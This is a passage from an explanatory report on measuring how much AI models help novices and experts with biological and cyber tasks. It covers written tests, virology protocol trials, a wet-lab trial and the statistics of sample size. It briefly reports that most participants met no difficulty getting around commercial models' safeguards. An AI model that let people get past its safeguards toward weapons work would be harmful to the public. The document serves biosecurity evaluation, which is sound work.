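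The study had 57 participants in two groups. Ten people, most with degrees in subjects such as English, psychology and film, answered six sets of written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. They were randomly assigned to work with or without models on longer tasks, including coding problems and a virology design exercise that could take up to 13 hours. Most of them did only one task. People without models could use ordinary internet search, but not its AI summaries.

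Novices with models were reported to be 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but the interval is for an odds ratio. The odds are the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of an incorrect one. Average accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which multiplies the odds by about four but accuracy by about three and a half. Even the lower end of the interval is a large effect.

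The average conceals wide differences between tasks:

| Task | Time limit | Novices with internet only | Novices with models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours per question | 5% | 28% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours per question | 10% | 41% |
| A coding task on gene fragments | 5 hours | 17% | 78% |
| Long-form virology design | 13 hours | 58% | 53% |

Novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets. The exception was the long virology exercise, where everyone already had the key research paper and the difference was not statistically significant. Models also made no difference on one of the coding tasks, where nobody in either group scored any points.

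Experts had previously taken four of the sets with internet access but no AI, and the novices with models outscored them on three. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the novices scored 41% and the experts 31%. The experts did better in molecular biology, scoring 33% against the novices' 25%. But the comparison favours the novices, who had up to an hour and a half per question on these tests, while the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes. The extra time may explain some of the novices' lead over the experts, but it cannot explain their lead over novices without models, who had the same limit.

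Models working alone often outscored novices who had models to help them. They scored 49% on the molecular biology questions, almost twice the novices' score. One exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, where novices with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. The organisers stopped collecting data on this exam early because some participants had found questions from it posted in full online.

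The participants' notes give some idea of how the models helped. Over 80% of people with models tried to check what they were told, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. When asked what had been most useful, 35% chose explanations of concepts and only 12% chose finding errors. Yet major corrections appeared an estimated 37 percentage points more often in work done with models, though the interval around this figure is very wide. People may have benefited most from help with finding errors, without particularly noticing it.

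Participants also recorded their best answer and their confidence in it every half hour. Those with models usually improved over time, while those without made little progress. Both groups were overconfident. When people with models said they were completely certain, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for people without models. Overconfidence would matter in an attack because someone who is sure of a wrong answer has no reason to look for a better one.

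Unlike the participants in Anthropic's trial, these novices used commercial models with safeguards. The study reports that 89.6% of those given models gave no sign of difficulty getting around the safeguards. That figure came from automated analysis of what participants wrote, and some may have met refusals without mentioning them. Many of the questions also concerned laboratory problems that a legitimate researcher might ask about, so the result shows little about how the safeguards would respond to an explicit request for help with a weapon.

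The main weakness is that some of the results come from few people. Six of the eight sets depend on the same ten participants, and usually only two people attempted each question. Hundreds of answers can show precisely how those ten performed, but they are weaker evidence about novices in general. Still, the gap is so large and consistent that chance is an unlikely explanation. On the virology and pathogen tests, novices with models got four to five times as many questions right.

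### Writing a virology protocol

Anthropic has also run virology protocol trials with biologists who have doctorates but no background in weapons or biodefence. They write a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. The method has been published, so they don't have to invent anything. Deloitte designed the trial and its marking scheme, which has 96 points and lists 18 critical failures, any one of which would prevent the whole procedure from working.

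The first detailed results appeared in November 2025 with Claude Opus 4.5. People using Opus 4.5 averaged a score of 67% and 5.8 critical failures. Those using Opus 4 in an earlier round had scored 50% with 8.4 failures, and those using Sonnet 3.7 had scored 40% with 9.6. Anthropic compared each group with a control group given the same amount of time, and calculated an uplift of 1.97 times for Opus 4.5, 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.32 for Sonnet 3.7.

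When Anthropic published the next round in February 2026, it gave Opus 4.5 a score of 61% and 5.6 failures, without explaining the change from its earlier figures. Secondary accounts therefore give different results depending on which document they used. The table uses the later figures.

| Model | Time allowed | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 8.4 |
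| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 days | 4.3 |

The number of failures fell by about half between Opus 4 and Mythos Preview, but not steadily. People using Opus 4.6 had one more failure on average than people using the older Opus 4.5, even though Opus 4.6 did as well or better on most of Anthropic's automated biology tests. The difference could be due to the small groups, which had ten people each, or to the Opus 4.6 group having one day less, although both groups had 16 hours of working time. A gap of about one failure between rounds is therefore weak evidence that one model helps more than another.

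The Mythos Preview result is somewhat stronger. Twelve people used Mythos Preview, ten used Opus 4.6 and six had only the internet, and all their protocols were marked under the same scheme. Anthropic reported that the Mythos Preview protocols were significantly better than the internet-only group's and, on average, better than those written with Opus 4.6. The best Mythos Preview protocol had two critical failures, the same number as the best Opus 4.6 protocol, and ten of the twelve had at least four. Mythos Preview also wrote five protocols on its own, as an agent, and these averaged 4.0 failures, so the biologists apparently added little to what the model could do without them.

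Between these rounds, Anthropic changed which results it would consider a warning sign. Before testing Opus 4.5, it registered two: an uplift of more than two times, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures. Opus 4.5 narrowly missed the first. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the failure threshold to 1.8 and no longer mentioned the uplift threshold. The lower failure threshold made no difference for Opus 4.6, which averaged more than 4.5 failures. But the next model, Mythos Preview, averaged 4.3, which would have met the original threshold.

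There is a good argument for the lower number. If a single critical failure stops a protocol from working, a protocol with four is not close to success. Anthropic had also called its original thresholds highly conservative from the start, and had said that it might revise them. But a threshold fixed in advance is useful partly because it doesn't depend on how later models perform. A developer that changes a threshold as its models approach it should also report the result against the old one, so that readers can judge the change.

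In a related trial, Anthropic gave 20 molecular biologists with doctorates up to 20 hours over three days to design novel biological workflows, a task with no published answer. Those with a model scored about twice as high as those with only the internet, but graders did not broadly judge any single plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed. Opus 4.6 gave no significant advantage over Opus 4.5. In another trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan catastrophic scenarios, and none produced a plan that graders considered both highly uplifted and likely to work.

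In June 2026, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers, but still placed the model below the CB-2 threshold. An outside critique on LessWrong, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, urged the company to run more evaluations with people and to work with third parties on new tests for that threshold.

### Cyberattacks

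Published evidence on cyberattacks is harder to interpret because some of the most relevant experiments study defence or education. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and Baruwal Chhetri, 2025) reports a controlled study in which 58 people worked with a language model on defensive tasks. Thirty-four tried to identify phishing emails, which trick people into giving away information or access, and 24 tried to detect network intrusions. With the model's help, people raised fewer false alarms about emails and missed fewer intrusions.

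This shows that a model can help people with little expertise make security decisions, but it is poor evidence about attacks. Recognising a phishing email only requires judging a finished message, while an attacker has to find a weakness and exploit it, often over many steps. A model might be much more or much less useful for that.

Capture-the-flag contests come closer to an attack. Players break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find a hidden piece of text, so organisers can score success automatically without anyone being harmed. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) examined how close AI could bring a novice to the performance of people who had attempted a national challenge. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) gave contestants an AI assistant at a live event, analysed 2,299 of their messages, and compared people against AI agents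 working alone. Both comparisons help explain how people and models work together, but estimating uplift would require comparing similar people attempting the same challenges with and without AI.

### How much has uplift grown?

Between 2024 and 2026, the results of desk-based biology trials went from no detectable uplift to large differences. The trials varied in much more than the model, so these results shouldn't be read as a single trend. RAND's teams planned attacks with chatbots that often refused, while the novices in the SecureBio and Scale AI study answered questions that had objectively correct answers. Some of the apparent growth may come from this difference in tasks, since a model could easily be more useful for answering questions than for planning.

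Anthropic's repeated trials are better evidence because the task stayed broadly the same as the models changed. They also compared people using each model with people who had only the internet. The figures below are ratios of average scores.

| Model | Weapons-acquisition plan | Virology protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.53 | 1.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.70 | not reported |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.53 | 1.82 |
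| Claude Opus 4.5 | not reported | 1.97 |

Both columns rise, with the largest increases at Opus 4. The last increase in the virology column is doubtful, because if Anthropic's revision of the Opus 4.5 score from 67% to 61% left the control group's score unchanged, the ratio would fall to about 1.8, the same as for Opus 4. But both tasks show the same overall trend, which is consistent with the fall in critical failures by the time of Mythos Preview. Newer models probably do help people write better plans and protocols, though exactly how much is uncertain.

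The increase also applies to both novices and experts. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, the estimated gains were larger for biologists than for students, even though students had more to learn. By 2026, people with film and English degrees answered several times as many biology questions correctly with a model as without one, and biologists with doctorates wrote significantly better protocols with a model. The two groups' tasks were too different to show which group gained more.

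All of these trials assess only written answers. In the virology trials, Anthropic emphasised that even a perfect protocol would leave a significant gap, because the procedure is difficult even for experts. A grader can check that a step is described correctly, but not whether the writer could carry it out, notice if it went wrong or afford to repeat it. Anthropic also said it did not know how uplift in its evaluations translates to the real world. The experts it surveyed generally agreed that tacit knowledge was important, but some thought people overstated it as a barrier.

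Written trials could also make people look less capable than they are. The protocols were scored as finished documents, and a critical failure counted as the end of the procedure. In a laboratory, someone might notice the mistake when a step failed, ask the model what went wrong and try again. Trials in which novices carry out the work themselves would test whether they can do this with a model's help.

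## What happened when novices were tested in a real laboratory?

Few uplift trials have taken place in a working laboratory, and most of those had ten participants or fewer. The main exception is the 2025 trial by Hong and colleagues. Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran it with 153 novices from late June to late August. The trial is the best public evidence on whether a chatbot helps a beginner do laboratory work.

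### Five tasks and no instructions

Four in five participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Each person worked alone for up to 39 sessions of four hours, or about a month of full-time work. They had a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts at five tasks:

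- Pipetting: measuring very small volumes of liquid accurately.
- Cell culture: keeping human cells alive and growing over several generations.
- Molecular cloning: joining pieces of DNA into two larger circular pieces, called plasmids.
- Virus production: getting cells to make a harmless virus that can't replicate by itself.
- RNA quantification: measuring how much of a particular RNA a sample contains.

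The core tasks were cell culture, cloning and virus production, because someone building a virus from its genetic sequence would need to do all three. The tasks used unrelated, low-risk materials, so nobody could combine the results into anything dangerous. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production, but they could attempt it even if they failed at cloning, because they received ready-made DNA.

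People in the treatment arm could switch freely between leading models from three companies. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that developers use to block dangerous requests, so those filters can't explain the result. The blinded graders mostly used instruments, for example to count living cells or read a DNA sequence, which left little room for judgement.

### Very few people finished

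The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues registered before the trial, was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with anything from models cutting the chance of success by about three quarters to models multiplying it by more than two and a half. Far fewer people completed all three tasks than the organisers had planned for, so the trial could have missed even a fairly large effect.

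The result still surprised most experts, according to METR (2026). Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 skilled forecasters and 47 specialists to predict it before it was known (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

The results for the separate tasks were more favourable to the models:

| Task | Internet only | With models | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
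|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 7% | 5% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

People with models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, but every confidence interval includes 1, the value for no effect. Some success rates were low partly because of the timetable. RNA quantification, for example, opened only in session 23.

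Cell culture came closest to a clear difference, with 68.8% of people with models succeeding and 55.3% of those without. This just missed the usual cut-off for statistical significance (p = 0.059). People with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average, and typically needed three attempts instead of four.

Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap in cell culture was wider, at 79.7% against 62.5%, and statistically significant. This evidence is weaker because it excludes the people who dropped out. Hong and colleagues also tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, which raises the chance that one result is statistically significant by luck. Still, the faster completion also suggests a benefit, and models probably did help with this task.

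### Signs of a modest benefit

Counting only completed tasks doesn't show how far the other participants got, so Hong and colleagues had also registered an easier milestone for each task, such as keeping cells alive for one generation instead of three. Participants with models reached the milestone more often than those without in cell culture, cloning and RNA quantification, and about equally often in virus production. None of these differences was statistically significant.

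The other signs of a benefit come from exploratory analyses, which can suggest an effect but can't confirm one. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people got past each one. The treatment arm was ahead at 21 of them, all but the final step of cloning. Active Site's shorter summary reports 16 of 17 steps, with the same exception. Neither count is as conclusive as it sounds, because the steps are not separate experiments. Anyone who finishes a task has passed every step in it, so a few persistent people can put their arm ahead at many steps at once.

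After seeing how rare success was, the researchers also combined all five tasks in a single analysis. It accounts for differences in task difficulty and individual ability, and uses the results on each task to inform the estimates for the others. For a typical task of this kind, it estimates that access to models multiplies the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 0.74 to 2.62. The upper end matches the one for the main outcome by coincidence. The analysis gives about an 86% chance that the models helped at all.

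The same analysis gives a risk ratio of 1.32 for completing all three core tasks, although people with models completed them slightly less often. Only nine people completed all three, so the estimate depends heavily on the separate tasks, where people with models mostly did better. That is a reasonable way to use limited data, but it assumes that models have broadly similar effects on different tasks, which the cloning results give some reason to doubt.

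An uplift of 1.4 is small, but gains can multiply across stages. If a model made success 1.4 times as likely at each of three independent stages, completing all three would be about 2.7 times as likely. The trial was too small to show whether this happens in practice.

### A pilot at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller experiment, which also gave a tentative result. The researchers recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The participants had about three days to get harmless bacteria to take up a piece of DNA and make a particular protein. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet.

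Three of the five people with o1 completed the task on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. A chemical analysis then confirmed the protein in samples from three people with o1 and two without. The gap had shrunk from two people to one, so o1 may have saved some people an attempt without much affecting who eventually succeeded, though this is a guess with only five people in each group.

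Staff also helped anyone who got stuck, which probably raised the success rate in both groups. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the trial could not reveal much uplift because the task was too easy to complete without AI. In the larger trial, the core tasks were too hard for this purpose, and almost nobody completed them.

In early sessions of the pilot, volunteers tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. It often told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button, and some people found the voice or the camera setup distracting. Switching to o1 seemed to fix the errors about equipment, but participants said its long answers slowed them down.

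Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend that future studies focus on recording such details instead of testing for statistical significance, because people vary so much and the groups will usually be small. They would then use the points where people go wrong to build automated tests for later models. These observations can explain why a model helps or fails to help, but a developer also has to judge how large the effect is, which requires a comparison with enough people in each arm.

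### Why didn't the gains on paper carry over?

AI had a much larger effect on written work. Novices with models answered about three and a half times as many biology questions correctly as novices without them. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, found a similar gap in protocol writing. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reports that non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

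The novices who answered the written questions used models from the same generation as those in the 2025 laboratory trial, so differences between the models are unlikely to explain why the results differed. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), which compares these two trials, concludes that AI is lowering the knowledge barriers to dangerous biology faster than the physical ones.

Text is a poor way to teach some laboratory skills. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Novices can learn how to avoid contaminating cells, or how to tell whether they look healthy, more easily by watching someone than by reading instructions. UK AISI also checked some AI-written protocols in a laboratory and found them feasible, so a novice could fail even with good instructions.

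Yet the results for the separate tasks don't fit this explanation well. The models seemed to help most with cell culture, which depends heavily on hands-on skill. Cloning begins with choosing which pieces of DNA to join, which can be done entirely on a computer, but the models made no visible difference to how many people completed the cloning task. When planning the trial, the organisers had assumed a large gain in cloning and a small one in cell culture.

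Wrong advice from the models may explain the cloning result better. Hong and colleagues found that the models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with access to the models submitted their first request for materials sooner than the control arm, but were no quicker to request the right ones. Joe Torres, a co-author of the trial, told the Hindustan Times that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

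A trained biologist might have caught many of these errors, but a novice had little knowledge to check them against. This lack of expertise may also explain why models look more useful in automated tests than in the laboratory. Experts write the test questions, using the right technical terms and including the relevant details. A novice at the bench has to notice that something has gone wrong, decide what to ask and describe the problem well enough for the model to diagnose it.

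Participants may also have got less out of the models than a skilled user would. They sent an average of 23 messages a day, but some barely used the models, and 40% never uploaded an image. By mid-2025, according to UK AISI, the best models outperformed experts at diagnosing laboratory problems from pictures.

However, Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were more successful at cell culture. Earlier experience with AI made no clear difference either. The best predictor they found was a test of non-verbal reasoning. Scoring one standard deviation higher on it was associated with almost twice the odds of success.

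These comparisons are weak evidence against poor elicitation because participants chose how much to use the models. People who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide any benefit from asking. The quality of the questions may also matter more than the number.

### What the notebooks and transcripts revealed

In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks to find out what had gone wrong. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) looked closely at the start of the cloning task, when participants had to work out which of 17 pieces of DNA to combine, and by what method, before doing any practical work. This seemed like a good test of the models, because a model with enough information should have been able to give the right answer.

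The original data had suggested that most people got this part right. Sixty people in the treatment arm requested materials, and Hong and colleagues recorded 56 of them as requesting the correct ones. Since only 12 people went on to succeed, most of the failures seemed to have happened at the bench. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were correct. Rodriguez and colleagues used the notebooks to check which pieces each person had actually used in their last attempt:

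| Stage of the cloning task | People with models |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the treatment arm | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 |
| Also used a workable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

In their last attempt, 31 of the 60 novices followed a plan that could not have worked. Of the 29 with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded. The original count implied a success rate at the bench of only 21% (12 of 56).

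The 41% is an upper-end estimate of how often these novices could do the practical work, because it leaves out everyone with an unworkable plan. Some of those people would probably have failed at the bench too, perhaps more often, since people who plan carefully may also work carefully. If all 31 would have failed, the success rate among the 60 would be 20%. Counting only the last attempt could also inflate the figure. Someone who chose the right pieces, failed at the bench and then switched to the wrong pieces would count as having had a bad plan and be left out.

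Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect advice, and argue that this partly explains the low uplift. UK AISI had found a related weakness in its own tests, where models could retrieve DNA sequences but struggled to assemble them in the right order. The figures in the table cover only people with models, so they can't show whether the models misled people more often than ordinary internet searches did.

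Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most and handle badly written prompts much better. The second improvement could be especially important for novices, who would need less skill to get a good answer.

A rough calculation suggests how much the result might have changed with better planning advice. Suppose all 60 people who requested materials had followed a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded. About 25 people would have completed the cloning task, or 32% of the treatment arm, compared with 18% of the control arm. The risk ratio would have been about 1.75 instead of 0.85. But if everyone with a bad plan would have failed the lab work anyway, better plans would not have changed the result.

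Newer models might also help with the practical work, so a new trial could find a larger effect than this. The effect could also be smaller, because correct advice helps only if a novice follows it correctly.

### How much of a barrier is tacit knowledge?

The reanalysis bears on a long-running dispute over whether the need for tacit knowledge protects the public from attackers who have instructions but no training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still describes non-experts' limited tacit knowledge and experimental skill as significant barriers. Michael Imperiale, a virologist at the University of Michigan, told the Hindustan Times that unleashing a deadly agent takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus.

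In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that people use “tacit knowledge” for skills that differ greatly in difficulty. Some of it is muscle memory, which comes with practice, and some is expert judgement that specialists could in principle write down but rarely do. An AI model might be able to supply that judgement, but it can't practise on someone's behalf.

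Jia and colleagues estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques such as pipetting in days with supervision, or in weeks without it. They estimate that learning to run a whole protocol or recognise common failures takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. They contend that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic skills, so a lack of laboratory experience offers little protection. As evidence that these skills are common, they cite the 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students, some still at school, who enter a bioengineering competition each year.

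The 2025 trial supports part of this argument. Without a teacher or AI, half of the control arm passed the pipetting test within about three days, and more than half eventually succeeded at cell culture. Many novices could evidently learn basic techniques on their own.

Combining several techniques was much harder. Only 12% of the control arm succeeded at virus production, and fewer than 7% completed all three core tasks. The degree and competition figures aren't evidence that novices could do this alone, because those students usually have teachers and teammates. But participants in the trial had only 156 hours, and a determined attacker could practise for much longer.

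The main disagreement is over whether an attacker could succeed with basic skills alone. Harmless tasks can't fully settle this. Active Site describes the virus in the trial as simpler to build than influenza, and the organisers had simplified the cloning. A real attempt might run into more problems that only an experienced scientist could solve. The reanalysis doesn't show how often that would happen, but it does show that poor bench skills were not the only reason novices failed. Many had a bad plan before they began the practical work, and better models could fix that without improving anyone's bench skills.

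### Newer evidence from laboratories

UK AISI also reported in 2025 that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had access to a model, but it has published few details. The result is difficult to interpret without knowing how many people took part or how a control arm performed. Some novices in the 2025 trial also succeeded at hard tasks, both with and without AI.

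UK AISI found that people who used the model more during the experiment were more likely to succeed, whereas Hong and colleagues found no clear relationship. The results may differ because the tasks differed or because UK AISI's participants were better at using the models. People whose experiments were going well may also have kept working with the model for longer.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a larger laboratory trial, or one that gave novices 2026 models. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a slightly larger randomised trial, with 157 participants, but it tested cyberattack skills. UK AISI commissioned that trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026.

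Money for further laboratory work may be available. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reported in 2026 that the United Kingdom had set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government funding and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. One of the lab's two aims is to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. Repeating the 2025 trial, which cost $1.9 million, would use very little of that budget.

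Automation could eventually make a novice's own laboratory skills less important. *From Protocol to Pipette* describes a scenario in which a novice uses AI to design an experiment and has trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, discusses a step in this direction at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, where a system called AutoDNA uses AI agents to turn written requests into molecular biology experiments. People still had to build the laboratory, prepare and replenish its supplies, and deal with some equipment failures. The demonstrations included no work on cells or animals.

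Turner notes that the AutoDNA work doesn't show that novices could use such a system for dangerous biology, or measure how much it would help them. But if an attacker could hand over the practical work to such a system, trials of written planning might become a better guide to the danger than trials in which novices do everything by hand.

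## How many participants does a trial need?

The 2025 laboratory trial had 153 participants, but only nine completed all three core tasks, four with models and five without. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky people can swing the result when success is that rare. If two more people with models had finished, the group with models would have been ahead. How many participants a trial needs depends mainly on how often people succeed without the model and how small an effect the organisers want to detect.

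### The standard calculation

Organisers start by choosing a significance level and a statistical power. The significance level, written α, is the chance of reporting an effect when the model makes no difference, and researchers usually set it at 5%. Power is the probability that a trial detects an effect of a given size if it exists. A trial with 90% power would miss such an effect one time in ten.

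Researchers also choose between a one-sided test, which checks only whether the treatment arm did better, and a two-sided test, which checks for a difference in either direction and needs about 23% more people for the same power. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test. This suits a safety trial because the worry is that a model helps, but it can't show that a model made people do worse.

For a task that people either complete or don't, and two arms of equal size, a standard approximation is:

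n = (zα + zβ)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

- n is the number of people in each arm.
- p₀ is the base rate, the share of the control arm that succeeds.
- p₁ is the share of the treatment arm that would succeed if the model had the effect in question.
- zα sets how far ahead the treatment arm must be, in standard errors, for the result to count as significant. It is 1.645 for a one-sided test at 5%.
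- zβ is the extra distance needed to reach the chosen power. It is 1.28 for 90% power.

The term in square brackets reflects how much the results vary by chance. The last term is the square of the gap between the two success rates, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of participants needed.

Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. The formula gives 8.56 × 0.393 ÷ 0.0467, or about 72 people per arm. A slightly more exact version gives 75, the number they reported. They aimed for 160 people in total to allow for dropouts, and enrolled 153.

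The sample sizes and power figures below are approximations from formulas of this kind, except where a source is named. They are least accurate when only a few participants succeed.

### When the base rate is wrong

The planned base rate of 18.8% came from pilot simulations. Hong and colleagues assumed that 53% of the control arm would succeed at cell culture, 58.5% at cloning and 42% at virus production, and that people who succeeded at cell culture would also tend to succeed at virus production. The actual rate for cell culture was close, at 55%, but only 18% succeeded at cloning and 12% at virus production. The base rate for completing all three tasks was 6.6%.

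Outside forecasts were closer but still too high. Parry and colleagues surveyed forecasters and specialists, who expected 12% of the control arm and 27% of the treatment arm to finish. A trial planned around those figures would have needed about 115 people per arm.

The table shows how many people each arm needs for 90% power at different base rates. A dash means the increase would take the success rate to 100% or more.

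| Base rate | To detect an uplift of 1.4 times | To detect a doubling | To detect a fivefold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12,700 | 2,500 | 310 |
| 6.6% | 1,800 | 350 | 35 |
| 20% | 480 | 90 | – |
| 50% | 100 | – | – |

When success is rare, the number of successes matters more than the number of participants. Detecting a doubling takes roughly 25 successes in the control arm and 50 in the treatment arm, whether the base rate is 1% or 6.6%. At 1%, organisers have to recruit far more people to reach those numbers.

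Few trials are that large. The 16 trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants, or about 55 per arm. At a 6.6% base rate, a trial of that size would have 90% power to detect an effect only if the model raised the success rate to about 27%. Detecting a doubling from 1% to 2% would take about 5,000 people in total, slightly more than the largest of the 16 trials had.

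Hong and colleagues recalculated their trial's power using the 6.6% base rate they had observed. They reported about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 (a success rate of about 12% in the treatment arm) and 73% for an odds ratio of 3 (about 17%). The formula gives slightly lower power, 33% and 67%.

Even these power figures are probably too high for the test the trial used. The organisers had registered a z-test, which relies on an approximation that is inaccurate when successes are few. Before they knew who was in which arm, they switched to Fisher's exact test, which calculates how often random assignment alone would produce a split at least as favourable to the model. This test is stricter with small counts, which reduces the power to roughly 25% and 58%. With nine successes in total, the result would have been significant only if at least eight were in the treatment arm.

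The trial could still have detected a very large effect. By the formula, it had about 90% power if models raised the success rate from 6.6% to 23%. METR gives 15 percentage points as an example of the uplift a future trial might find, and detecting that would take about 90 people per arm. A repeat of the trial would need to be only slightly larger to detect that increase, but more than four times as large to detect a doubling of the success rate.

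### How small an effect matters?

The number of participants a trial needs depends on the smallest effect that would concern its organisers. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests a fivefold uplift as an example and recommends at least 95% power. At a 6.6% base rate, detecting a fivefold uplift with 95% power takes about 44 people per arm, so the 2025 trial was easily large enough to do so. If a doubling would be dangerous, a trial needs about 440 people per arm for the same power.

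Kelly and colleagues propose a stricter significance level of 0.5%, which would raise the number of people needed to detect a doubling from 350 to about 600. They also note that testing whether an effect differs between groups takes about four times as many people as testing for the effect itself. Organisers might therefore need about 1,400 people per arm to find out whether a model helps biology students more than other novices.

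Secret AI use in the control arm also increases the number of participants a trial needs. If a quarter of the control arm used the model and benefited as much as the treatment arm, detecting the same doubling would take about 670 people per arm instead of 350.

### Testing for the absence of uplift

A trial with low power will usually find no significant difference, whether or not the model helps. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* therefore recommends an equivalence test for researchers who want to claim that there is no important uplift.

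In an ordinary test, researchers start by assuming that the model makes no difference and look for strong enough evidence to reject that. In an equivalence test, they instead assume that the uplift is too large to tolerate and look for strong enough evidence that it is smaller. Before the trial, they set an equivalence margin, which is the largest uplift that would still be tolerable. They can claim that there is no important uplift only if the whole confidence interval lies below this margin. A full equivalence test also rules out a large negative effect, but a safety trial only needs to rule out a large positive one.

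When the margin is a risk ratio and the model truly has no effect, the number of people per arm is approximately:

n = (zα + zβ)² × 2(1 − p₀) ÷ p₀ ÷ (ln M)²

Here M is the margin and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the base rate is 6.6% and the organisers want to rule out a doubling, so M is 2. The formula gives 8.56 × 28.3 ÷ 0.48, or about 500 people per arm. That is over six times the size of the 2025 trial, and more than the 350 per arm needed to detect a real doubling.

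The number depends heavily on the margin. Ruling out an uplift of 1.5 times would take about 1,500 people per arm, while ruling out a fivefold uplift would take only about 95. The number also depends on whether the margin is a ratio or a difference. At a 6.6% base rate, a doubling equals a rise of 6.6 percentage points, but ruling out the rise takes fewer people, about 240 per arm. Ruling out a doubling takes more because the trial also has to estimate the base rate. Organisers who could choose between a ratio and a difference after seeing the data might be able to turn a failure into a pass.

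These calculations assume that the model has no effect. If it has a small effect, the true uplift is closer to the margin, and the trial has to be more precise to tell them apart. Hong and colleagues estimated an uplift of about 1.4 times when they pooled all five tasks. If that were the true effect on completing the core tasks, a trial would need about 1,600 people per arm to show that the uplift was less than a doubling.

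Hong and colleagues designed their trial to detect uplift and did not set an equivalence margin. The upper limit of the confidence interval for their main result was 2.62, so the trial would have met a margin of 3 but not 2. Picking 3 now would mean choosing the margin to fit the result.

### When nobody succeeds

If none of the n participants in a trial succeed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

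Suppose none of the 77 people with models had completed the core tasks. The rule would then put the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the success rate at 3 ÷ 77, or about 4%. If the true rate were 4%, there would still be a nearly 5% chance that all 77 would fail, and a higher rate would make that less likely. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 people without a single success.

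The rule puts a limit on the success rate of participants who have the model, rather than on uplift. If nobody in the control arm succeeds either, the trial can't provide a useful upper limit on the risk ratio, because the base rate could be close to zero.

### Getting more from each participant

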